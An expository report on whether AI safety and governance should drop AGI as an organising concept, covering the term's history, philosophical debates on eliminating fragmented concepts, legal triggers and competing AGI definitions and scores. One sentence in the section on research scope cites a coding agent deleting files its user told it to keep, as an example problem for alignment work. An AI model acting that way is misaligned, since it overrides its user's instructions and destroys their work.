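# Should AI Alignment and Governance Frameworks Abandon AGI as an Organising Concept?

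## What is AGI, and what work is the concept asked to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad abilities at or above the human level. Most older AI systems were narrow. A chess program, for example, cannot sort mail. An AGI could play chess, sort mail and answer questions about tax law, much as one educated person can, without engineers rebuilding it for each task. Writers agree on this rough idea but differ on how broad the abilities must be, which humans to compare them with, and how to test for them.

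Some people think such systems already exist. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. People have nonetheless arranged a company's mission, many forecasts and a very large commercial contract around AGI. A concept used to arrange goals, forecasts, rules or research is an organising concept. The question here is whether people who work on AI safety and regulation should stop using AGI as one.

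Astra is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, so one model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks of many steps and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. It also defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. AI governance is broader and means steering how people build and use AI through laws, treaties, company policies and the bodies that enforce them.

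### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Gubrud wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that new manufacturing technology and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. In his account, people limit the scale of industry and armies because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A state that replaced them could order its whole war machine into action without delay or resistance.

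The definition in *Nanotechnology and International Security* follows from that worry. An advanced AGI would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. It need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared that it could replace a person in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

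Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the researchers who made the term popular arrived at it separately around 2002, learning of his paper only some years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. According to his *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, another researcher in the group, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together.

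Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the existing term "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of programs like the chess player Deep Blue. And philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine with the right behaviour really has a mind, rather than about what the machine can do. He also acknowledges weaknesses in the term "AGI". No real system is totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of "intelligence".

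Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, gave the name to a body of work that had lacked one, and distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Gubrud had used the term for a kind of machine, defined by the people it could replace, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin used it for a research programme, which does not need an end point. Gubrud's definition suggests an end point, but even he doubted that AI would ever match it neatly. He thought real systems would probably evolve through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

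### Breadth, level and uneven ability

AGI differs from narrow AI in the range of tasks it can do, not in how well it does them. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who thinks AGI arrived with those early models, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in most or all domains. Others, he said, mean a machine with consciousness or a soul. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

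AI systems are also jagged, meaning that a single system performs very unevenly across tasks. People's abilities are uneven too, but the gaps in AI are wider and appear in more surprising places. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence published in February, reported that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. DeepMind researchers described a similar profile in March 2026. According to the summary in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, frontier models beat most people at mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but lag behind most people at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations.

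A system like that passes people in one skill after another, possibly over many years, so anyone who wants a single date for when it "reaches the human level" has to decide which skills count and how many are enough.

### Four jobs for one concept

How much this matters depends on what people want the concept for. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI by the legal research institute LawAI, makes a similar point about definitions in general. Researchers define AI in order to build it, social scientists to study its effects and legislators to regulate it, and a definition that suits one purpose may suit another badly. It helps to separate four uses of the concept of AGI.

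The oldest use of the term AGI is as the name of a research goal. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to making AGI benefit everyone and describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A goal can be useful even if it is vague. Medical researchers work for health without agreeing on what health is or having to identify when they have achieved it.

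Forecasts demand more of the concept, because someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 disagree only if they have the same event in mind. In late August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. At about the same time its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put OpenAI 80 per cent of the way there. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era followed about a week later. Huxiu counts three answers from one company within ten days. The three men presumably knew the same systems well, so their answers probably differed more because they had different milestones in mind than because they knew different things about the technology.

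Some people have also used AGI as a trigger, which places the strictest demands on the concept. Drink-driving law is a convenient model. Legislators want to keep people who are too impaired to drive off the road. Police officers cannot easily measure impairment at the roadside, but they can measure alcohol in the breath, so alcohol serves as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Operationalisation means turning "too drunk to drive" into a test with a definite result. The legal limit is a threshold, the level at which the category applies. It is also a trigger, because crossing it brings a stated consequence, in this case the possible loss of a licence. An exhausted driver who has drunk nothing passes the test and may still be dangerous, but everyone can find out who is over the limit.

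OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, had a trigger of this kind. Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, and at first the agreement included no objective test for this. In April 2026 the two companies replaced the condition with fixed dates.

Proxies can serve their purpose less well over time. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, according to LawAI, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls did less and less to keep computing power from adversaries. Turning a concept into a measurable test also requires choices that the concept leaves open. On Huxiu's figures, GPT-6 Astra could work alone for about 12 hours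 at a success rate of 50 per cent, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. A rule covering any system that can do a full eight-hour working day unaided would therefore apply to Astra only if it used the lower success rate.

A law can mention AGI without making it a trigger. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a commentary for LawAI, rank the section among the act's most notable AI provisions. The committee's duties include a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but the section's list of definitions does not include AGI. The omission matters little because the committee's timetable does not depend on what AI systems can do. The Secretary of Defense had to establish it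 by 1 April 2026, and its authority expires at the end of 2027. The term indicates roughly what officials should consider, and a rough meaning may be enough for that.

The last use of the concept is to set the scope of alignment research. One research group might focus on AGI and study how people could correct a system that outdoes them in most fields at once and whose work they can no longer check. Another might focus on the agents now on sale and study why a coding agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone. Their work overlaps, and either group might discover something the other needs. But they would choose different experiments, and a funder with money for only one group would have to decide which problem comes first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment without mentioning AGI, so the problem can at least be stated without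 the concept. It is harder to say whether researchers would still choose the right experiments without it.

### What abandoning AGI could mean

"Abandon AGI" can mean dropping the word, dropping AGI as a trigger, or dropping the idea that one threshold in AI capability matters more than all the others. These are separate proposals, though people often argue as if accepting one meant accepting all three.

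The most familiar objection to AGI is to the word itself. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. They argue that the vagueness helps technology executives take in enormous private and public sums while avoiding accountability. If they are right, clearer vocabulary would make the executives' promises easier to check, but a new word is not necessarily clearer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids "AGI" because it sounds too much like science fiction. His replacement, "powerful AI", still refers to a single milestone, which he forecast for late 2026 or early 2027.

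OpenAI and Microsoft did roughly the reverse. They removed the AGI trigger from their contract, and OpenAI kept using the term. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger tied to it and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. Brockman could use it more freely in September than a year earlier, when a formal declaration might have ended Microsoft's rights.

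Goertzel did much to popularise the term "AGI" and still uses it, but he told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and the other early AGI researchers expected machines to go straight past it. His remark counts against treating human level as the most important threshold. Some other threshold could still matter most, such as the point at which AI systems can improve themselves without human help.

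The positions are also independent in principle. Someone can deny that any single line matters most and still want a trigger, just as most countries set a voting age even though nobody believes a person changes overnight on an eighteenth birthday. The law needs a line somewhere, and a slightly arbitrary one that everybody can check may be enough. Someone else can believe that AGI will be the most important event in human history and still refuse to write it into a contract, because they think no court could tell when it had happened.

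## When should a scientific concept be dropped, split or kept?

Like AGI, some older scientific terms have proved both hard to define and hard to give up. Biologists have more than thirty definitions of "species", and chemists have several of "acid". Psychologists who once studied "memory" now study working memory, long-term memory and many other kinds. Philosophers call it fragmentation when one term is found to cover several distinct things that can each occur without the others.

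When a broad scientific term covers several distinct things, philosophers of science mostly respond in one of two ways, according to *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism* (Conix and Chi, 2020). Eliminativists would drop the broad term and use only narrower ones. Pluralists would also use the narrower terms, but keep the broad one as a heading for them. Both sides broadly agree that the choice should depend on whether the broad term helps researchers achieve their aims, but they disagree about how much it helps and what counts as help.

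The most developed argument for eliminating a scientific term concerns "concept" as psychologists use the word, for something in one person's head, such as what you know about dogs. A scientific concept like "species" is different, because it is a term that many people share, but the steps of the argument apply to scientific terms generally.

### Machery's argument for elimination

The philosopher Edouard Machery made the argument in a 2009 book, *Doing without Concepts*. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, he starts with a definition. Your concept of dogs is the information about dogs that you keep in long-term memory and use by default when you classify things, reason or understand speech. "By default" means that the information comes to mind without special prompting. For example, most people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man because they don't think of day-old or arthritic cheetahs,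 which can't.

Machery then argues that this definition covers at least three different things. A prototype is information about what dogs are typically like. An exemplar is a memory of a particular dog, such as Fido. A theory, in the psychologists' sense, is knowledge of causes, such as why puppies resemble their parents. Psychologists had argued for decades about which of these a concept was. Machery answers that most people have all three for most things, and that different experiments bring out different ones. People recognise a typical bird faster than an odd one, which prototypes explain well. But when researchers asked tree experts how widely a fact about some trees would apply to others, the experts often reasoned about causes and paid little attention to which trees were typical.

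People can also reach different answers depending on which store of information they use. Machery and Seppälä asked people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Between 20 and 80 per cent of participants, depending on the pair, accepted both. Machery thinks the most likely explanation is that people consult a theory of tomatoes for one sentence and a prototype for the other.

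A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of a common cause. Samples of water behave alike because they consist of the same molecules, so a chemist who measures the boiling point of one sample learns something about the rest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* points out that a category is no help in generalising or predicting if its members have little in common, and gives the example of a purported category made up of women, fire and dangerous things.

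Machery argues that "concept" fails this test. Prototypes, exemplars and theories contain different information, people use them in different mental processes, and people probably acquire them in different ways. All three are stored in long-term memory and used in higher thought, but Machery defines concepts by these features, so they aren't discoveries about concepts.

It doesn't follow that there are no concepts, and Machery deliberately avoids saying so. Prototypes, exemplars and theories exist, and the question is whether psychologists should have a single word for them. If a word fails to pick out a natural kind, that creates only a presumption against it, and the benefits of dropping it must still be weighed against the drawbacks. Without the word "concept", psychologists would sometimes have to use a clumsy phrase like "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition". But they would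 stop looking for one theory that fits all three kinds and start asking how the kinds work together and what happens when they conflict.

The argument is weakest in this weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Several critics objected that "nutrient" and "representation" also cover very mixed collections, yet nobody wants to abolish those terms. Machery replied that nobody is trying to build a general theory of representations, whereas psychologists keep trying to build one of concepts. The reply is reasonable, but it means that variety alone is no longer enough reason to eliminate a word. There must also be evidence that the word misleads researchers, and Machery concedes that this part of his case is partly speculative.

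### What a broad term can still do

In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, one of the replies published alongside Machery's 2010 summary, Weiskopf accepts much of Machery's evidence and draws the pluralist conclusion. He argues that concepts are a functional kind, meaning that they belong together because of what they do. For example, a sundial and a quartz watch have almost no mechanism in common, but "clock" is still a good category for explaining how people keep appointments. In his account, creatures with concepts can think about things that are not in front of them and combine ideas freely, and psychologists need the category to explain how.

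He also gives an example of a distinction psychologists would lose. The visual system may store prototypes for recognising shapes. A prototype used in thought is different, because a person can combine it with other ideas and can have one for something invisible. Psychologists who could speak only of "prototypes" could not state this difference. Machery could fall back on his longer phrase about higher cognition, but Weiskopf suspects that "higher" cognition just means the kind that involves concepts, in which case the phrase still relies on the idea Machery wants to drop.

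Animals raise a similar difficulty. In the blog post *Keeping concepts in context*, Weiskopf notes that the list of prototypes, exemplars and theories is drawn from humans. Other animals might represent the world quite differently, and we would need a more general term to compare them with us. But Machery thinks comparative psychologists would learn more by finding out which species have prototypes and how they use them. He also thinks that sharing a function is not enough to make things one kind. Ribosomes and transfer RNA, for example, both help cells build proteins, but biologists still treat them as different kinds.

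Weiskopf proposes a "Take one, Leave one" rule, under which anyone who wants to remove a term should also offer a substantive plan for organising what remains. Machery meets this standard fairly well, since he supplies three replacement terms and a list of neglected questions to go with them. Showing only that a word has several meanings would not be enough.

Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, challenges Machery's definition of a concept, on which the argument depends. The definition includes only information that comes to mind by default, regardless of the situation. Many psychologists now think that people assemble the relevant information afresh each time, and without the words "by default" the separate stores might turn out to be parts of one thing. Löhr revisits the tomato example and argues that people, given a moment to think, can work out that a tomato is a fruit that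 shops keep with the vegetables. Their scattered beliefs about tomatoes are therefore connected in a way that their beliefs about gold and water are not.

Löhr argues that Machery has not given enough reason to deny that concepts are a natural kind, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they are. His objection is still a useful warning that whether a term looks fragmented depends partly on the definition one starts with, so a critic can make it look fragmented by choosing a narrow one.

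Different things can also be made to look like one. Another of the 2010 commentators, David Danks, had shown that one mathematical framework, which represents each concept as a network of linked variables, can reproduce the behaviour that all three theories predict. He suggested that prototypes, exemplars and theories might be special cases of one thing. Machery answered that differential equations describe predators and prey, nerve impulses and money, and nobody infers that these are a single kind of process. This seems right, because a common formula may be a reason to look for a common cause but doesn't show that there is one.

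Samuli Pöyhönen, a philosopher of science, thinks the two sides are stuck because both assume that every scientific term is meant to name a natural kind. Machery's reasoning follows a scheme in which scientists should split a category that turns out to be mixed, lump together categories that turn out to be alike, and eliminate a term that matches no real category. Pöyhönen calls this scheme simplistic because it rests on that assumption. He would distinguish three types of scientific concept that philosophers have conflated under the label "natural kind".

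Researchers can use a term for purposes other than naming a kind. Conix and Chi describe an investigative use, in which a loose term helps people start studying something they don't yet understand. "Gene" is their main example. According to the philosopher Kenneth Waters, the early geneticists had no grand theory of how organisms develop. They found mutations that interfered with a biological process, and used them to manipulate the process and see how it worked. Biologists have since found that "gene" has at least three distinct uses. Another philosopher, Fiona Cowie, thinks the friction between those uses helped produce discoveries, and that dropping any of them too early would have made the relations between them harder to see.

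But almost any term could be defended this way. Ian Hacking, a philosopher who wanted to abolish the term "natural kind", suggested taking a discussion that advances some science, deleting every mention of natural kinds, and seeing whether it gets clearer. He expected that it would. Conix and Chi reply that the term directs philosophers to a real pattern in how scientists classify things, and they offer publication data to show that it holds a research community together. The data are weaker support than they may appear, because a community can also form around a bad idea. Conix and Chi's case depends more on their further claim that this community is making progress.

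### The dispute over "species"

Biologists face the same choice with "species". One common definition is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile offspring. Others group organisms by common descent or by the way of life to which they have adapted. Lizards that have long been separated on two islands might become two recognisably different lineages but still interbreed if brought together. They would be one species by the interbreeding definition and may well be two by descent. The interbreeding definition cannot sensibly be applied to organisms that reproduce without sex.

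In 1992 the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky proposed eliminating the term "species". Conix and Chi report that he thought it was not useful for communication among biologists, who could instead say "biospecies", "phylospecies" or "ecospecies", depending on which they meant. The proposal is appealing in the lizard example, where one biologist who reports forty species on an archipelago and another who reports sixty may have seen the same animals and counted them under different definitions.

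Ingo Brigandt replied in 2003 that having many species concepts is no reason to abandon the general one, which he called useful and theoretically important. He introduced the idea of an investigative concept, which Conix and Chi later borrowed. Living things seem to fall into fairly distinct groups, and biologists can use "species" for that pattern while they work out what produces it, even if the answer differs between birds and bacteria. The reply fits the general view in Brigandt's *Natural kinds and concepts* that people introduce philosophical concepts, like scientific ones, for particular purposes, and that those purposes determine whether an account of a concept is appropriate.

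Ereshefsky later changed his mind about removing the word "species", although he still thought its definitions disagreed. By 2010 he thought the word was too entrenched to remove, since students learn it early, field guides use it and governments write it into laws. He also saw no pressing need to remove it so long as biologists were careful.

### Why terms fragment, and when to drop them

Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers argued in 2017 that it might be best to drop a term in some discussions and keep it in others, a position they call selective eliminativism. In their view, philosophers in disputes like this usually present a false choice between dropping a term altogether and keeping it everywhere.

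Their argument starts with the claim that most scientific terms will probably fragment into several meanings. People who ask "What is X?" usually test an answer by looking for counterexamples. If a bachelor is an unmarried man, then the Pope is a bachelor, which sounds wrong. Someone revises the definition, and someone else finds another exception. Most philosophers and psychologists have concluded that hardly any word has a definition without counterexamples, so a field accumulates several imperfect definitions of the same term.

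That is not yet fragmentation, because everyone might go on searching for the correct definition. Fragmentation begins when researchers judge definitions by what they can do with them. For example, scientists who build artificial cells may like a definition of "life" based on evolution, because they can observe in the laboratory whether their creations evolve. The same definition is of little use to someone looking for life on another planet, since no mission lasts long enough to see anything evolve. Once researchers care more about usefulness than about counterexamples, each group can use the definition it needs without either being wrong.

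Researchers also stretch terms as a science grows. They introduce a term when they know only a few of the relevant phenomena, then extend it to later discoveries that are similar but not quite the same. Taylor and Vickers offer "boiled egg" as a concept that has not fragmented, but only because no scientific theory has used it. Anyone who thinks that an important scientific term has just one proper meaning should be able to explain why it hasn't been stretched in this way.

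If they are right, a long list of rival definitions is by itself only weak evidence against a term. Legg's collection of definitions of "intelligence" is roughly what one would expect for any idea that many kinds of researchers have found useful.

Taylor and Vickers argue that the case for dropping a term gets stronger as people use it for more theoretical purposes, because each purpose tends to change its meaning slightly. The case also gets stronger the more an argument depends on the term. Both factors vary between discussions, as does the chance that participants will notice they mean different things. For example, mathematicians use "geometry" in many ways, but this does no harm in mathematics because no proof depends on what counts as geometry.

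Their main example comes from the philosophy of physics. In 2005 Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics, the pre-quantum theory of electric charges and fields, is inconsistent. Gordon Belot and others disagreed. Vickers concluded that Frisch and Belot had almost the same theory in mind, but that the small difference was enough to make Frisch's version inconsistent and Belot's consistent. On this view, they would have made more progress by identifying which assumptions conflict instead of debating whether "classical electrodynamics" is consistent.

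Keeping the word and defining it may not prevent misunderstanding. Frisch had explained how he was using "theory", but his critics still objected to a claim he had not quite made. Taylor and Vickers infer that readers bring their own meanings to a familiar word regardless of how the author defines it. They also think that repeating a definition at every use makes the word redundant.

A term that is too imprecise for one purpose can still be kept for others. Engineers may call a material "hard" because it resists scratching, denting or breaking. When they compare two alloys, they should name the property they measured, but in most conversations "hard" is fine. Taylor and Vickers think Machery has shown that "concept" is fragmented, but they still use the word freely in their own paper because nothing in it depends on exactly what the word means. They see much of the dispute between Machery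 and Weiskopf as a difference of emphasis, with Machery describing where "concept" causes trouble and Weiskopf describing where it is useful.

This is a sensible compromise, but it probably understates the harm of dropping a term. Taylor and Vickers think that dropping a word unnecessarily does no significant harm and merely shows excessive caution. That is plausible for electrodynamics, where a few specialists can write a longer sentence and lose nothing, but less so for "species", which appears in textbooks, museum labels and statutes. Their two guidelines also address only the danger of keeping a term. Weiskopf's prototypes and Brigandt's unexplained pattern are benefits of keeping one, and a decision has to consider those too.

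### Replacing a vague concept, or fighting over it

Researchers can also replace a vague concept with a more precise one for some purpose, without claiming that the new one is what people meant all along. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap called this explication and set out the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it for scientific use with a narrower category that excludes them. Similarly, "temperature" replaced "warm" for many scientific purposes.

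Carnap sets four conditions for a good replacement concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to be used in most of the same places. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept mainly means that it supports many general statements. And it should be as simple as the other three conditions allow. Zoologists accept some loss of similarity for the sake of fruitfulness when they exclude whales from fish, because many general statements about fish would be false if whales were included.

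Operationalising a concept guarantees only that it is exact. A rule that counts people as intelligent if they can recite a thousand digits of pi would be exact, but nobody would learn anything worthwhile by applying it.

Before any of this, one has to say which use of the old word needs improving. Carnap thought people used "probability" for two different things, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. He thought both deserved a precise replacement, and that defenders of each had wasted effort attacking the other side's answers to a different question. An explication of one therefore does not refute an explication of the other.

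Even this would not settle the disputes over some words. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. His conditions are strict, although people sometimes use the phrase for any word that provokes arguments. The concept must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and that can change in ways nobody can foresee. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word, and must defend its own use against theirs.

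Gallie added two more conditions to separate such concepts from mere confusion. All sides must trace their use of the concept to an original example whose authority they accept, and their continuing rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that example achieved. Supporters of democracy, for instance, may look back to the same long history of popular struggles while disagreeing about whether free elections or social equality matters more.

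Splitting such a term doesn't settle much. A biologist loses nothing by writing "phylospecies", but if a reformer offered "electoral democracy" to one side and "egalitarian democracy" to the other, both would want to know which was real democracy, because the praise attaches to the unqualified word. Much the same can happen with a word that brings prestige or money, even if it has no original example and the rivalry benefits nobody. In that case Gallie's theory gives no reason to value the argument, but it helps explain why clearer vocabulary may not end it.

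### Four questions

None of these philosophers offers a complete test for whether to drop, split or keep a term. The four questions below are this report's own synthesis of their arguments.

1. Do the senses come apart in the cases at hand?
2. Does the single word cause errors in this context?
3. Can narrower terms do each job?
4. Does anything useful depend on the broad term?

The first question is about cases because different definitions may classify everything people actually encounter in the same way. A zookeeper who has to tell lions from zebras can use any definition of species. The same question applies to rival definitions of AGI. Answering the second requires examples of actual mistakes, or at least a good reason to expect them, because nearly every word could cause confusion. The third includes Weiskopf's demand for a workable replacement. A good answer to the fourth should pass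 a test like Hacking's, which is to remove the broad term and see what is lost.

Whether to drop, split or keep a word can depend on how it is being used. A birdwatcher's field guide can keep the word "species", because its various senses mostly pick out the same birds. Two teams comparing the number of species on their islands should say whether they are counting biospecies or phylospecies, because the two counts can differ. A biologist needs the broad term to ask why life comes in distinct groups at all, and whether bacteria form them in the same way as birds.

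### Where law differs from science

Science is an imperfect guide to laws and contracts, because a legal term has to settle disputes. The people in Machery and Seppälä's experiment could say that a tomato was in a sense a fruit and in a sense not, but the customs collector of the port of New York had to decide whether to tax it. An American tariff act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not most fresh fruit, and the Nix family, who were importers, sued the collector to recover the duty on their tomatoes. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) the Supreme Court ruled against them. It accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but held that the act used words in their ordinary sense, in which tomatoes are vegetables because people eat them with dinner rather than as dessert.

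A legal term with several senses is likely to cause more trouble than a scientific one. Biologists have done good work for decades without settling what a species is, but a court has to decide what a term means, and one side loses as a result. The parties also have a reason to prefer whichever sense suits them, whereas the mistakes that worry Taylor and Vickers happen among people who are trying to understand one another.

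But stipulated definitions work better in law than in philosophy. The US Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations that interbreed. Few biologists would define a species this way, but officials who apply the act have to. A litigant who ignores the statute's definition will probably lose, whereas Frisch's critics could ignore his without consequence.

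Taylor and Vickers' advice to avoid terms on which a great deal depends also needs adjusting for law. A legal trigger depends entirely on its chosen term by design. That is a strong reason not to choose a fragmented term, but drafters can't leave the condition out, because the rule would then either never apply or always apply. They need to use another word, a number or a date instead, or give somebody the authority to decide.

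Legislators sometimes rely on that last option, as when they require "reasonable care" and let judges work out what it means. This is tolerable when there are many cases and most are small, because people can learn from each ruling roughly what the law requires. It offers much less guidance for a term that will apply only once, with a great deal of money at stake.

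## Do rival definitions of AGI give the same answer about the same system?

Most definitions of AGI can sound alike because they compare a machine with "humans", but using one to sort real systems into AGI and not-AGI requires deciding what to measure, which humans to compare with, and what result counts as a pass. The choice of humans alone can change the answer. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average of everybody. A translation program might easily beat a randomly chosen person, who probably doesn't speak the language, and still lose to any professional translator.

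### Comparing machines with workers

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, an assessor would list the kinds of paid work, decide how much each counts, and test whether the system does more than half of the total better than the people who do it now.

In the charter's definition, "most" work could mean most occupations, most tasks or most wages, and a system that did all the world's bookkeeping but none of its nursing would score differently on each. The charter also doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have or whether manual work counts. Paraphrasing the definition can change the standard further. Fortune (2026), reporting on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, paraphrased it as doing *all* economically valuable work as well as or better than humans, which is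 far stricter about breadth (all work rather than most) and slightly more lenient about level (matching humans is enough).

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more definite economic test, although he prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. As Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent passes for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without learning that it is a machine. AI counts as transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used a cruder economic measure, $100 billion in profits.

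*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's best-known proposal, also compares machines with people who are good at the task, but the task need not be paid work. It uses a grid with two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six rows for performance. Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator. An "Emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human. A "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. "Exceptional" comes next, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

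A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The comparison group for each task contains only people who have the relevant skill, so an assessor would compare a system's English essays with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The rating depends on what the system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors of September 2023 as Emerging because they wrote short essays at a Competent level but were still weak at mathematics and factual accuracy.

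The grid also shows that two respectable definitions can be far apart. Morris and colleagues think that Competent best matches what most people have meant by AGI, but that OpenAI's threshold of replacing labour fits better at Exceptional, two levels higher. If they are right, a system could be AGI in the ordinary sense for years without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter.

A weakness of the grid is that it classes systems as only "narrow" or "general". A system that can do forty kinds of office work and one that can do four hundred would both count as general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The grid also lacks a standard set of tests, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge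 that until one exists, people will have to place systems approximately.

### Comparing machines with minds

An economist might care whether a system can do an accountant's job, while a psychologist might care whether it can remember, reason and pay attention. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the psychologist's approach and defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of statistical work on which test results tend to go together, and most major intelligence tests now draw on it.

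The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and a system needs 100 per cent to be AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and 6 for hearing. It scored 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knew, and 3 for speed. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

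Averaging can make a system with uneven abilities look closer to human than it is. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 per cent, although many employers would find it useless. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the same ten scores using a family of averages controlled by an exponent *p*. The usual formula raises each score to the power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Smaller values give the weakest abilities more influence, and as *p* approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 has at least one score of zero, so its overall score would fall from 57 per cent to zero even though its answers had not changed.

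The choice of average affects how far away AGI seems, but not what counts as reaching it, because under any of these formulas a system scores 100 per cent only if it gets full marks in all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system with no long-term memory could fail their test and still replace many translators.

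In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Shane Legg published a second framework, which also divides the mind into ten parts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Unlike the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, it has a separate entry for attention but none for mathematics.

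Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten values, with no official pass mark. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

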